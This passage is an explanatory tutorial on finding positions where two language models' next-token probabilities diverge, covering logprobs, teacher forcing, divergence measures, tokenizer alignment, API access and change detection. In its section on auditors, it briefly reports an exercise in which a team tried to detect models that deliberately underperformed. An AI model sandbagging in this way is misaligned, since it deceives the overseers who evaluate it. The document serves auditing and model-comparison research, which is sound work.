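# Locating positions where two language models' next-token distributions diverge

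## What it means for two models to disagree at a position

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When two models receive the same text, their probabilities are often close, but at some positions they are far apart. Researchers locate those positions to compare models, usually related ones, such as a model before and after further training, or a large model and a smaller one trained to imitate it. The method needs a text, both models' probabilities at every position in it, and a measure of how far apart those probabilities are.

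### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single digits. Each model has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, often more than a hundred thousand entries long. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

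$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result, one probability per token, is the next-token distribution. *Select to Think* (2026), a paper on pairing a small model with a large one, writes it as $p(\cdot \mid s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token written so far. The probability a model gives a token depends on this preceding text.

Suppose someone asks "Is the shop open?" and, to keep the arithmetic small, suppose that only four tokens can begin the answer. Model A's logits are 1.61 for "Sadly", 1.10 for "No", and 0 for both "Yes" and "The". The powers of $e$ come to about 5, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Model B's probabilities for the same four tokens are 0.02, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.03. (Adding the same amount to all of A's logits would leave its probabilities unchanged, so a logit means something only next to the model's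 other logits.)

Most software reports logprobs, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A's logprob for "Sadly" is ln 0.5, or −0.69, and B's is ln 0.02, or −3.91. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes too small to handle, so it is easier to add their logprobs.

Entropy measures how uncertain a single distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

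Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and with four tokens it can reach at most ln 4, about 1.39. A's entropy here is 1.17 and B's is 0.55, so B is more certain. Entropy is different from disagreement, though the two are easy to confuse. Two models that both spread their probability evenly over the same four tokens have the maximum entropy and agree perfectly. If one model puts all its probability on "Yes" and the other puts all of it on "No", both entropies are zero and the models disagree completely. The terminology adds to the confusion because a fork token, when comparing models, is a token at a position where two models disagree strongly, but some papers use a similar name for positions where one model is uncertain.

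### Scoring a fixed text

Both models now score a complete answer, "Sadly, the shop is closed." They process the finished sentence without generating any text. At every position, the researcher records each model's prediction for the next token. A position is one place in the text, with everything before it as context.

This is called teacher forcing. The term comes from training, where the model predicts each token from the true text so far instead of from its own earlier predictions. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) credits the technique to Williams and Zipser in 1989. It also works for evaluation. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator joins the question to a fixed answer and feeds in the whole string, and a single pass gives a prediction at every position of the answer.

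With invented but plausible numbers, the two models might score the sentence like this:

| Token in the text | Probability under A | Probability under B | Gap in logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadly | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.22 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| shop | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| closed | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| . | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.07 |

The sentence is about 36 times as likely under A as under B. The first word, "Sadly", accounts for nine tenths of the gap in log probability, because B would hardly ever open with it. But once "Sadly" is in the text, B gives "closed" almost as high a probability as A does.

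The comparison therefore shows where two models' predictions diverge given the same preceding text. The texts they generate on their own may differ in other ways. If B had generated its own text, it would probably have begun with "No", and the contexts in the other six rows of the table would never have occurred.

When a model makes a mistake, its disagreement with another model may appear only in the tokens leading up to that mistake. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a large "teacher" model grades a small "student" model's text token by token, with a higher penalty where the two models' predictions differ more. One graded text answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher penalized the tokens that begin the phrases leading to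 the wrong answer. The final answer itself got no penalty, because the preceding text made it entirely predictable.

The same thing happens within numbers. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) compares models token by token on a question about a chart. The models' tokens for numbers are single digits, and disagreement about a number appears at its first digit.

Conversely, two models can make very similar predictions on a fixed text and still generate different outputs. Each generated token conditions the ones after it, so a small early difference can change the rest of the text. *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation* (2026) warns that good teacher-forced prediction alone does not imply good generated output, which for code is usually judged by whether the finished program runs correctly.

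### How much, where, and whether it matters

A comparison of two models can address how much they differ overall, where they differ, or whether the differences matter. The answers to these questions can be very different. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for all three, comparing the 1.5-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek's R1.

On AIME, a mathematics competition, the small and large models gave different final answers to 45% of the questions. Fu and colleagues ran the small model over 7.6 million tokens of the large model's text, on mathematics, coding and general questions, and found that the two models' top choices differed at only 10.8% of positions. Many of these were minor differences in wording, such as "let us" and "let's". To identify the differences that affected meaning, the researchers had the large model finish the sentence twice,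 once from each model's token, and used a third model to judge whether the two continuations differed in meaning, logic or conclusion. They were judged to differ at 4.9% of all positions, a little under half of the positions where the models' top choices differed.

The 45% and the 10.8% come from different sets of questions, so nobody can derive one from the other. The test for "matters" is a model's judgment of one sentence, which is weaker evidence than a changed final answer. Still, the pattern fits Fu and colleagues' explanation that the two models agree almost everywhere and diverge after a few crucial tokens.

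Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) treat the second and third questions separately in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*. They count forks, which they define as positions where the two models' top tokens differ. In another experiment, they replace tokens at forks and check whether the final answer improves, "rather than assuming that loss concentration identifies useful corrections."

A disagreement can also matter in two ways. Changing the token may change the result of the task, or a person may learn something worth knowing about the model by reading it. Neither implies the other. A consistent preference for "let us" will never lower a model's score in a mathematics competition, but a reader can notice and describe the habit. A token that changes the answer to a problem may be a "so" or a "the" from which a reader learns nothing.

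### Who looks for the positions

The first group is auditors, who want to find unplanned behavior in a newly trained model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a standard evaluation detects only what its designers built it to measure. Auditors can instead compare the new model with one that people already know and look for what has changed. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares this to software review, in which a programmer approving an update reads the fifty lines that changed and not the other million.

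This aim is called model diffing. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) used the phrase in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* for a research direction of Olah's team, which was to compare models systematically and work out how they differ at the level of concepts. According to LessWrong's *model diffing* entry, Anthropic's interpretability team popularized the phrase in 2024, and it sometimes refers only to changes in a model's internals. In the broader sense, it includes comparing outputs such as next-token distributions.

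In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) suppose that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing "base" model, mostly reweights behaviour the base model already had, because it typically uses a small fraction of the computation that went into that model. They offer this as a reason to expect a comparison of the two models to be informative. Such a comparison could help auditors. In an exercise the paper cites, a team trying to identify models that deliberately underperformed classified only one of five correctly.

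Researchers also compare models' token choices to study what training changes. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined what turns a base model into a chat assistant and whether the change goes beyond style. They took the assistant's answers and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. There, the text comes from the trained model, and the comparison shows how the base model would have to change to match the trained model.

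The third group is engineers who want the quality of a large model at close to the price of a small one. If the two models agree at most positions, the small one can write most of the text. In *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (2026), the large model contributes only short corrective segments at selected points. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) combines a specialist model with a general one and chooses which to follow at each token based on how much they disagree.

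Unlike the other two groups, engineers often have to guess from the small model alone where the two models disagree. An auditor has time to run both models on everything, but an engineer who runs the large model at every token to find out where to use it may save very little computation. *Nudging* (2024) steers a base model with tokens from an aligned model, meaning one trained to behave as an assistant. It selects positions where the base model's top token has a probability below 0.5. Only 11% of positions met that condition, but they included over 80% of the positions the method was meant to find. Uncertainty in one model is therefore a useful hint that two models disagree, although uncertainty and disagreement are different quantities.

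### From single likelihoods to whole distributions

Strobelt, Hoover and colleagues (2021) presented LMdiff, an early tool for this kind of comparison, in *LMDIFF*. The user picks two models and a text, and the tool colours each token red or blue according to which model gave it the higher probability or the better rank. A token's rank is its place in the model's list of candidates, with 1 for the most likely. Strobelt and colleagues included ranks because, unlike probabilities, they don't depend on a scaling factor in the softmax. They also offered a version that treats every rank beyond 50 as 50, because they considered the difference between ranks 1 and 5 more important than the difference between 44 and 60.

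LMdiff could also search a large collection for the texts on which two models differed most. One example compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to replicate GPT-2's output, on a common-sense question with its correct answer. GPT-2 ranked the answer third, while DistilGPT-2 ranked it 466th. Strobelt and colleagues treated such a find as an anecdote that suggests a hypothesis, which must then be tested with statistics that the tool does not provide. They also required both models to share a vocabulary and split text into tokens the same way, since otherwise the positions do not line up.

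Comparing only the probabilities that two models give the token in the text can miss a disagreement about all the other tokens. In the shop example, had the answer begun with "Yes", both models would have given its first token a probability of 0.10. The gap would have been zero, even though A's most likely token is "Sadly" and B gives "No" a probability of 0.85. LMdiff partly addressed this by counting how many of the two models' top ten tokens differed. Strobelt and colleagues left the KL divergence, a standard measure over the whole distribution, out of the interface because they found the numbers too hard to interpret.

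Most later researchers accepted that drawback. Lin and colleagues tracked the KL divergence alongside rank and probability, and the Qwen Pilot Team used a related symmetric measure. Kocher and colleagues go furthest, using the change in every token's logit, including tokens so unlikely that neither model would ever generate them. *BehaviorBox* (2025), however, still compares the probabilities that models assign to the text itself. It mostly does so by word, because tokens are harder for people to read and harder to align between models that tokenize text differently.

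### The procedure

An experiment by Kempf and colleagues on two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite illustrates the whole method. They had one of the models answer real users' prompts, then fed each answer to both models and collected the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every position. Many commercial services provide no more than this. They then computed a divergence for each position from these probabilities.

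Raw divergence does not rank positions well, so the method divides it by the two models' combined entropy. This favours positions where the models actively disagree, rather than those where both are merely unsure. At each of the highest-scoring positions, the answer is cut off and each model writes twenty short continuations from that point. Another model then reads the two sets and proposes descriptions of how they differ.

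Other researchers follow the same steps up to the choice of positions, then proceed differently. The Qwen Pilot Team and Li and colleagues swap one model's token for the other's and let the text continue to a final answer, which tests whether the position affects the result. Kocher and colleagues don't select positions. They count which tokens gain most across thousands of contexts and look for a common theme among them.

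## Choosing the text and obtaining the probabilities

A comparison can find disagreement only at positions that occur in the chosen text. If the answer in the shop example had begun with "No", both models would have had a different context after the first word, and they might have disagreed in other places.

### Whose answers to score

The text can come from model A, model B, both, or another source, such as web pages. Each choice can miss differences that another would show.

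Suppose B is a version of A fine-tuned to end medical answers with a sentence advising the reader to see a doctor. When both models score A's answers, which lack that sentence, this change appears only at the end of the answer, where A would stop and B would continue. B's answers contain the whole sentence, so when both models score those, A's low probability for the sentence's first word marks where it begins.

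Suppose fine-tuning removed a habit, such as citing studies that do not exist. B's answers contain no such citations, so scoring them reveals at most a few places where A would have started one, whereas A's answers contain the citations in full. In general, a text shows the habits of the model that wrote it, and the other model's habits appear only where that model gives a different word higher probability.

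Several of the experiments described above, including that of Kempf and colleagues, used only one model's text. This takes less compute than scoring both models' answers, and some purposes require only one model's text. But an engineer who plans to let a small model write most of the text needs to know where the models diverge in contexts the small model creates, including those that follow its own mistakes. The large model's text contains few such contexts. Fu and colleagues measured their 10.8% figure on the large model's answers, and the rate in the small model's answers could be different.

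Web text favours neither model and is available in any quantity. *Diff Mining* (Kocher et al.) uses it to look for traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text. However, some behaviour depends on a request, so a model that has learned to refuse certain questions may show no sign of it on a page that contains no questions.

The prompts limit a comparison in the same way. If fine-tuning changed only the answers to tax questions, a thousand prompts about cooking will probably not reveal the change, whichever model writes the answers.

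### Scoring each answer with its own model as reference

Scoring both models' answers raises the question of which model to treat as the reference. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's, so it changes when the models swap places. It goes naturally with text that the first model wrote. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two models and $y$ is an answer, then

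$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\sum_t D\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The left side is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete answers. The right side adds up the divergences at every position $t$ of an answer, given the preceding text $y_{<t}$, and averages these totals over answers sampled from $P$. The equation holds only if the average is over $P$'s answers. In the shop example, half of A's answers begin with "Sadly" but only one in fifty of B's do, so an average over B's answers would give almost no weight to the positions after "Sadly".

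Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this matched design in *Features as Rewards*. They had trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to make fewer false factual claims, and wanted to know where its predictions had changed. Both the original and the trained model wrote long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then searched the web and labelled each claim as supported or not supported. The researchers computed the KL divergence between the two models on each answer, using the model that wrote the answer as the reference. They then averaged the divergence separately over the tokens in supported and unsupported claims.

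| Who wrote the answers | Mean KL, supported claims | Mean KL, unsupported claims | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0127 | 0.0166 | 31% |
| Trained model | 0.0151 | 0.0187 | 24% |

The increases in the last column are calculated from the means in the paper's appendix, although its main text gives them as 10–20%. The models disagree more on false claims than on true ones in both sets of answers. Scoring only the original model's answers would have left open whether this pattern depended on who wrote the text.

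The standard deviations across answers run from 0.007 to 0.012, while the gaps between the means are about 0.004, so the divergence on a single claim is weak evidence of whether that claim is true. Prasad and colleagues also warn of large variation between training runs. They think the pattern suggests that training changed the model mainly where it had been making things up. The averages can't distinguish this explanation from another, which is that models are often less certain when they write false claims, and two uncertain distributions have more room to differ.

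The table also does not show that the models disagree more on the trained model's text in general, because both the text and the direction of the KL divergence differ between its two rows. A researcher could separate the two effects by computing both directions on both sets of answers, which requires no further model runs if the full distributions were saved.

### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation formatted with a template. Control tokens, normally hidden from users, mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. Developers choose different control tokens, and a base model may not have been trained on any of them. Two models can therefore receive different inputs for the same visible text, and some of the divergence between their predictions will come from the templates.

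*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) measures the effect of the wrapping within a single model. It presents each of 75 texts in three versions, as a message from the assistant, from the user, and from the system, the role that usually carries a developer's instructions. The model scores each version by teacher forcing. The comparison uses only positions inside the message, which all three versions share. At each position, the method removes the control tokens from the distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The result for each text is the median KL divergence over its positions.

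The method leaves out the last position of the message, where the next token is normally a control token that closes the turn. Suppose that after "the shop is closed." a chat model gives this closing token a probability of 0.98, "We" 0.015 and "Please" 0.005. Removing the closing token and rescaling the other two would raise them to 0.75 and 0.25. The comparison would then treat these words as the model's main predictions, although their combined probability was only 0.02.

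Removing control tokens can also hide a real difference. A model that has learned to give shorter answers will assign the closing token a higher probability at the end of many sentences, and removing that token discards this difference. Researchers studying answer length should record the closing token's probability separately.

The same experiment uses the divergence between the user and system roles as a baseline. It divides the divergences that involve the assistant role by this baseline to see whether the assistant role has a larger effect than another change of role. As a control, it keeps the text in a user message and changes one word in the sentence that introduces it, replacing "the hospital's record" with "the school's record". Someone comparing two models can similarly score one of them under both templates first, to check how much of the divergence comes from the template alone.

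Another option is to leave out the templates, so that both models receive identical input. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for evaluating models, can send raw text to a model. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a page of the Inspect documentation, recommends this for scores based on logprobs, because role markers and special tokens would distort them. However, the chat model is rarely used with text in this format and may behave less like an assistant. Both options therefore have drawbacks for comparing a base model with its chat version, and the positions that stand out both with and without the template are the safest to interpret.

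### Models with different tokenizers

A base model and its fine-tuned version usually split text into tokens in the same way, but models from different developers often do not, so comparing their tokens directly can give misleading results.

Suppose one tokenizer has "shopkeeper" as a single token, and its model gives it a probability of 0.3. Another tokenizer splits the word into "shop" and "keeper", and its model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Since 0.6 times 0.5 is 0.3, both models give the word the same probability. Comparing only the first tokens, 0.3 and 0.6, would wrongly suggest that the models disagree. The extra token would also shift the second model's later tokens by one position relative to the first's.

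However, many tokenizers share most of their boundaries. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares several, including those of Llama, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, by dividing the number of boundaries two tokenizers share by the number that occur in either. The overlap is high for every pair. At a shared boundary, both models have processed the same characters, so a researcher can add up each model's logprobs from there to the next shared boundary and compare the totals.

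This works for the words in the text, but it does not give a divergence over all the alternatives, because the two vocabularies contain different candidates. It therefore has the weakness described earlier for single likelihoods.

Another approach takes both models down to bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte, and many other characters take several. As *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out, several token sequences can spell the same string of bytes, and a model may spread its probability over all of them. The probability of a byte string $x$ is then the sum over every token sequence $y$ that decodes to it:

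$$p(x)=\sum_{y\,:\,\kappa(y)=x} p(y)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the function that turns tokens back into bytes. If the vocabulary allowed both, "shopkeeper" as one token and "shop" followed by "keeper" would count toward the same total. Multiplying the probabilities along the usual split, as in the example above, leaves out the other splits.

A model's token probabilities can be converted exactly to byte probabilities without retraining, but the conversion can be slow. In *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect models, byte-level evaluation took several hours on 40 examples, while the standard method took a few minutes. The public code also relied on spaces between words and needed extensive changes for Chinese and Farsi.

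Spaces cause a problem even in English. Most modern tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so " closed" is one token. If a researcher cuts a text just after "the shop is " and keeps the final space, the model can no longer choose that token, which distorts its prediction. This "prompt boundary problem" arises whenever someone cuts a text where the tokenizer would not. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) relates the difficulty of computing next-word probabilities to this problem.

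*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares a byte-level model with a token-level one, both trained on the same ten billion bytes in the same order. Because the models split text differently, it scores both on identical spans of bytes, with identical text before each span. The token-level model predicts better in all three domains tested (text, code and mathematics), by 4.9% to 9.3%. The paper also reports how much this result changes when the preceding text is not controlled. This control matters even more for finding individual positions, where a single misaligned token can look like a strong disagreement.

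### Obtaining logprobs for a given text

Scoring a fixed text requires the model's probabilities for tokens that the researcher supplies, but many services report logprobs only for tokens that the model generates. With such a service, a researcher could see how probable "No" was when B wrote it, but not how B would have continued after A's "Sadly".

Anyone who can run a model can get around this. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. For every prompt token except the first, which has nothing before it, vLLM's `prompt_logprobs` option returns the token's logprob and rank, along with those of the $k$ most likely tokens at that position. If the prompt token is among those $k$, it appears only once.

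In the shop example, a request to model B with $k=2$ would return three entries for the first word of the answer:

| Token | Logprob | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sadly (the given token) | −3.91 | 4 |
| No | −0.16 | 1 |
| Yes | −2.30 | 2 |

Setting the number of logprobs to −1 returns them for the whole vocabulary. For a 100,000-token vocabulary and a 1,000-token text, that is 100 million logprobs, or about 400 megabytes at four bytes each. To store less, researchers can compute the divergence at each position and discard the distributions, or keep only the most likely tokens and accept an approximate divergence.

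Inspect supports the same option for models that run on vLLM, either directly or through Amazon's SageMaker service. It has built-in scorers that use the option to compute perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative logprob and measures how well a model predicts a text. One scorer covers the whole text, and another only a target at the end, such as an answer after a question. Unless the user specifies the target or its length, the second scorer counts only the last token. Streaming, which delivers output piece by piece, must be off.

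Perplexity reduces a text to a single number, so comparing models position by position requires the per-token logprobs from which it is calculated. UK AISI's examples request only one likely token per position. That is enough to calculate perplexity, but calculating a divergence between the models' distributions requires more tokens at each position.

If a service returns logprobs only for generated tokens, a costly workaround may be to request them one position at a time. The researcher sends the text up to the position of interest and asks for one new token with its most likely alternatives, then adds the next token of the fixed text and repeats. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) uses such a loop to demonstrate automatic completion, adding one word at a time to "The best thing about living in Toronto is the" and collecting the model's suggestions at each step.

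The substitute takes 500 requests for a 500-token answer. Those requests contain about 125,000 tokens of the answer in total, plus the user's prompt 500 times, whereas vLLM needs one request with 500 tokens of answer. The substitute also requires a service that can continue a half-finished assistant message. If the service treats the fragment as a new message from the user, the model will reply to it, and the probabilities will be for a different context. A token outside the returned list has no exact probability, and the researcher knows only that it is no more likely than the last token listed.

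### What commercial services return

In late 2026, outsiders can get little of this from the leading American developers.

OpenAI's *Create a model response* documents logprobs for output text, with likely alternatives for each token. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests can include logprobs only when reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no logprobs, which OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms for Astra (September 3, 2026).

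Documentation does not always match what a service returns. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested earlier OpenAI models in spring 2026. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the generated token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 now returned twenty, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Sending a few test requests is worthwhile before designing an experiment around a service.

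Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned the logprob of each generated token and of up to twenty alternatives, as Dong describes. A user later found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs and asked why in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum. The reply, in August 2026, was that the change was intended and applied to 3.X models. Kempf and colleagues' method needs logprobs from both models, so it can't be repeated through the same service on two Gemini 3 releases. The reply predates Gemini 4, so those models may behave differently.

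Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible API for Claude does not return logprobs. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists both logprob settings as "Ignored" and the corresponding response field as always empty. A request for logprobs therefore produces no error, and their absence may go unnoticed unless the program checks for them.

Other companies also sell access to models, many of which have published weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, surveyed OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. They could reach 710 endpoints, each being one provider's version of one model, and 164 of these (23%) returned logprobs for generated tokens. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five per token, xAI returned eight, and the others returned twenty.

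A complete comparison is therefore possible mainly for people who can run both models themselves, such as the developers' staff or, when the weights are published, anyone with enough hardware.

### Comparing a model with itself first

The same model can give different logprobs for the same text. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the one-letter prompt "x" for two weeks in August 2025, and the logprob of each token fluctuated around an average.

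Identical requests can return slightly different logprobs because of small rounding differences. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different graphics processors. The random choice of tokens doesn't cause this variation, because the logprobs are computed before that choice.

Even on one machine, the same model can produce different results with and without a cache. The cache saves time by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the program doesn't have to compute them again at every step. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) runs a model with the cache on and off, using 16-bit numbers. It computes the KL and JS divergences between the two distributions at every step and notes the first step at which the generated tokens differ.

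Whether an error in the probabilities changes a model's top token depends on how close the two leading tokens are to a tie, so the size of the divergence alone does not determine it. If a model gives "so" 0.501 and "then" 0.499, a tiny error reverses their order, whereas a much larger error would leave the order unchanged if the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. Any method that counts positions where two models' top tokens differ will therefore include some near-ties that could reverse within a single model.

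If a researcher saves A's logprobs while A writes its answers with the cache on, but obtains B's by scoring the finished text in one pass, some of the measured difference will come from the procedures rather than the models. It is safer to score the finished text in one pass with A as well, using the same program, number format and hardware for both models.

Before comparing A with B, a researcher should therefore measure how much each model diverges from itself, by scoring the same text twice under realistic conditions and computing the same divergence that the main comparison will use. If 99% of positions stay below 0.001 in these self-comparisons, a divergence of 0.0005 between A and B is no evidence of a difference, while one of 0.5 is far above the noise. Without this baseline, averages as small as the 0.013 to 0.019 in Prasad and colleagues' experiment are hard to judge.

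Averaging over repeated requests lowers the noise. Chauvin and colleagues rely on this to detect whether a provider has changed a model. They send the same prompt $N$ times in each of two periods and compute each token's average logprob, $\bar a_i$. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, they give it the lowest logprob in that list. The difference between the periods is the average gap over all $n$ tokens observed:

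$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test checks whether $S$ is larger than noise would produce. It pools all $2N$ responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of $N$, and recomputes $S$ for each split. If very few random splits give a value as large as the original, the model has probably changed. A researcher could apply the same test to two models at one position.

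Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or removing some of them. With ten one-token samples per period, the test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on answers to algebra questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model hourly for a year would cost about $0.14 with logprobs and $332 with the algebra questions.

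They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were to models with published weights, which users might expect to stay fixed. No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. In one case, the text of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

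If a researcher using commercial services collects A's logprobs in June and B's in August, a provider's update in July may look like a difference between the models. Alternating requests to A and B within the same hours reduces that risk, and repeating a few of A's early requests at the end can show whether A has changed.

### Estimating probabilities by sampling

If a service returns no logprobs, a researcher can still ask for the next token many times and count the results. The estimates are rough. If a token's true probability is $p$ and the researcher takes $n$ samples, the standard error of the estimate is

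$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a token's true probability is $p=0.5$, an estimate from 20 samples has a standard error of 0.11, so an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6 would be quite normal. For the difference between two models, each with 20 samples, the standard error is 0.16. Two identical models that each choose between two equally likely tokens would appear to differ by about 0.13 on average. Reducing the standard error for one model to 0.01 takes 2,500 samples.

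The probabilities of unlikely tokens are even harder to estimate from samples. Model B assigns "Sadly" a probability of 0.02, so the chance that it never appears in 20 samples is $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. If it never appeared, the researcher would know that B seldom opens with "Sadly", but not whether the probability was 0.02 or 0.0001. That difference matters for measures that depend on the ratio of two probabilities.

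The number of requests grows with the length of the text. Taking 20 samples at each position of a 500-token answer requires 10,000 requests per model, and taking 2,500 at each position requires 1.25 million. Sampling is therefore better for examining a few positions already chosen by other means than for finding them.

Some services restrict sampling further. Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per request, so every sample needs its own request. Recent Claude models accept only the default top_p of 0.99, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 99%, so the rarest tokens never appear, however many samples the researcher takes. A reasoning model's first visible token follows a hidden chain of reasoning that can differ each time, so the token's frequency is an average over many contexts rather than its next-token probability given only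 the visible text.

Sampling works much better when the goal is only to detect whether a model has changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied for most likely. When the temperature, which controls the randomness of the choice, is at its minimum, most prompts give the same first token every time. On a border input the first token varies, and even a minute change to the model can break the tie so that only one of the tokens appears.

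The researchers find border inputs by sending each candidate prompt three times and keeping those that produce more than one distinct token. With up to 2,000 candidates, they found at least one border input for 76% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's own log about redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

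Border inputs use near-ties between possible next tokens to detect that a model has changed, because even a small change can upset a near-tie. These near-ties also produce false disagreements when two models are compared. A border input does not locate the positions in a longer text where the old and new versions disagree. The method also depends on low temperatures, which GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models do not accept.

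## Measuring disagreement at one position

To rank positions by how much two models disagree, a researcher has to reduce the two lists of probabilities at each position to one number. The usual measures do this differently and can rank the same positions differently.

### The measures

For the first word of the shop answer, model A assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Sadly", 0.30 to "No", 0.10 to "Yes" and 0.10 to "The". Model B assigns them 0.02, 0.85, 0.10 and 0.03.

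KL divergence (the letters stand for Kullback and Leibler) compares probabilities by their ratios. For each token, take the logarithm of the first model's probability divided by the second's, weight it by the first model's probability, and add up the results:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With A first, "Sadly" contributes 0.5 × ln 25, or 1.61. "No" contributes −0.31, "Yes" contributes nothing and "The" contributes 0.12, for a total of 1.42. This is the average of A's logprob minus B's logprob over many first words sampled from A. With B first, the total is 0.78. KL is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. It is infinite if the second model gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under the first.

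JS divergence compares each model with the average of the two, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

In the example, the probabilities in $M$ are 0.26, 0.575, 0.10 and 0.065. A's divergence from $M$ is 0.175 and B's is 0.258, so JS is 0.216. Swapping the models does not change JS. JS reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), only when no token has nonzero probability under both models.

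Total variation uses differences instead of ratios:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Here it is 0.55, which means that 55% of the probability would have to move to other tokens to turn A's distribution into B's.

Two simpler measures need only token rankings. Top-token disagreement records whether the models' most likely tokens differ, as "Sadly" and "No" do. The second measure is the rank of one model's token in the other model's list. Lin and colleagues call the rank of the chat model's top token in the base model's list its "base rank". A position is "unshifted" if the rank is 1, "marginal" if it is 2 or 3, and "shifted" if it is greater than 3. Rank depends on which model supplies the token: A's top token, "Sadly", is fourth in B's list, while B's top token, "No", is second in A's.

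| Measure | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Both models' probabilities for every token | Most of what happens to tokens the first model hardly ever writes |
| JS divergence | The same | Which model changed in which direction, and how extreme a ratio is once it is large |
| Total variation | The same | Ratios: a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.51 |
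| Top-token disagreement | Each model's likeliest token | Any change that leaves the same token on top |
| Rank | One model's token and the other's ordered list | The sizes of the probabilities |

### Three positions

Suppose that two models disagree at three places in their answers.

At the first position, a formula is about to begin. One model assigns probability 0.98 to a single dollar sign and 0.02 to a double dollar sign, and the other model has these probabilities reversed. Kempf and colleagues found a position like this when comparing two Gemini releases. All twenty continuations from one release began with the single sign, and all twenty from the other began with the double.

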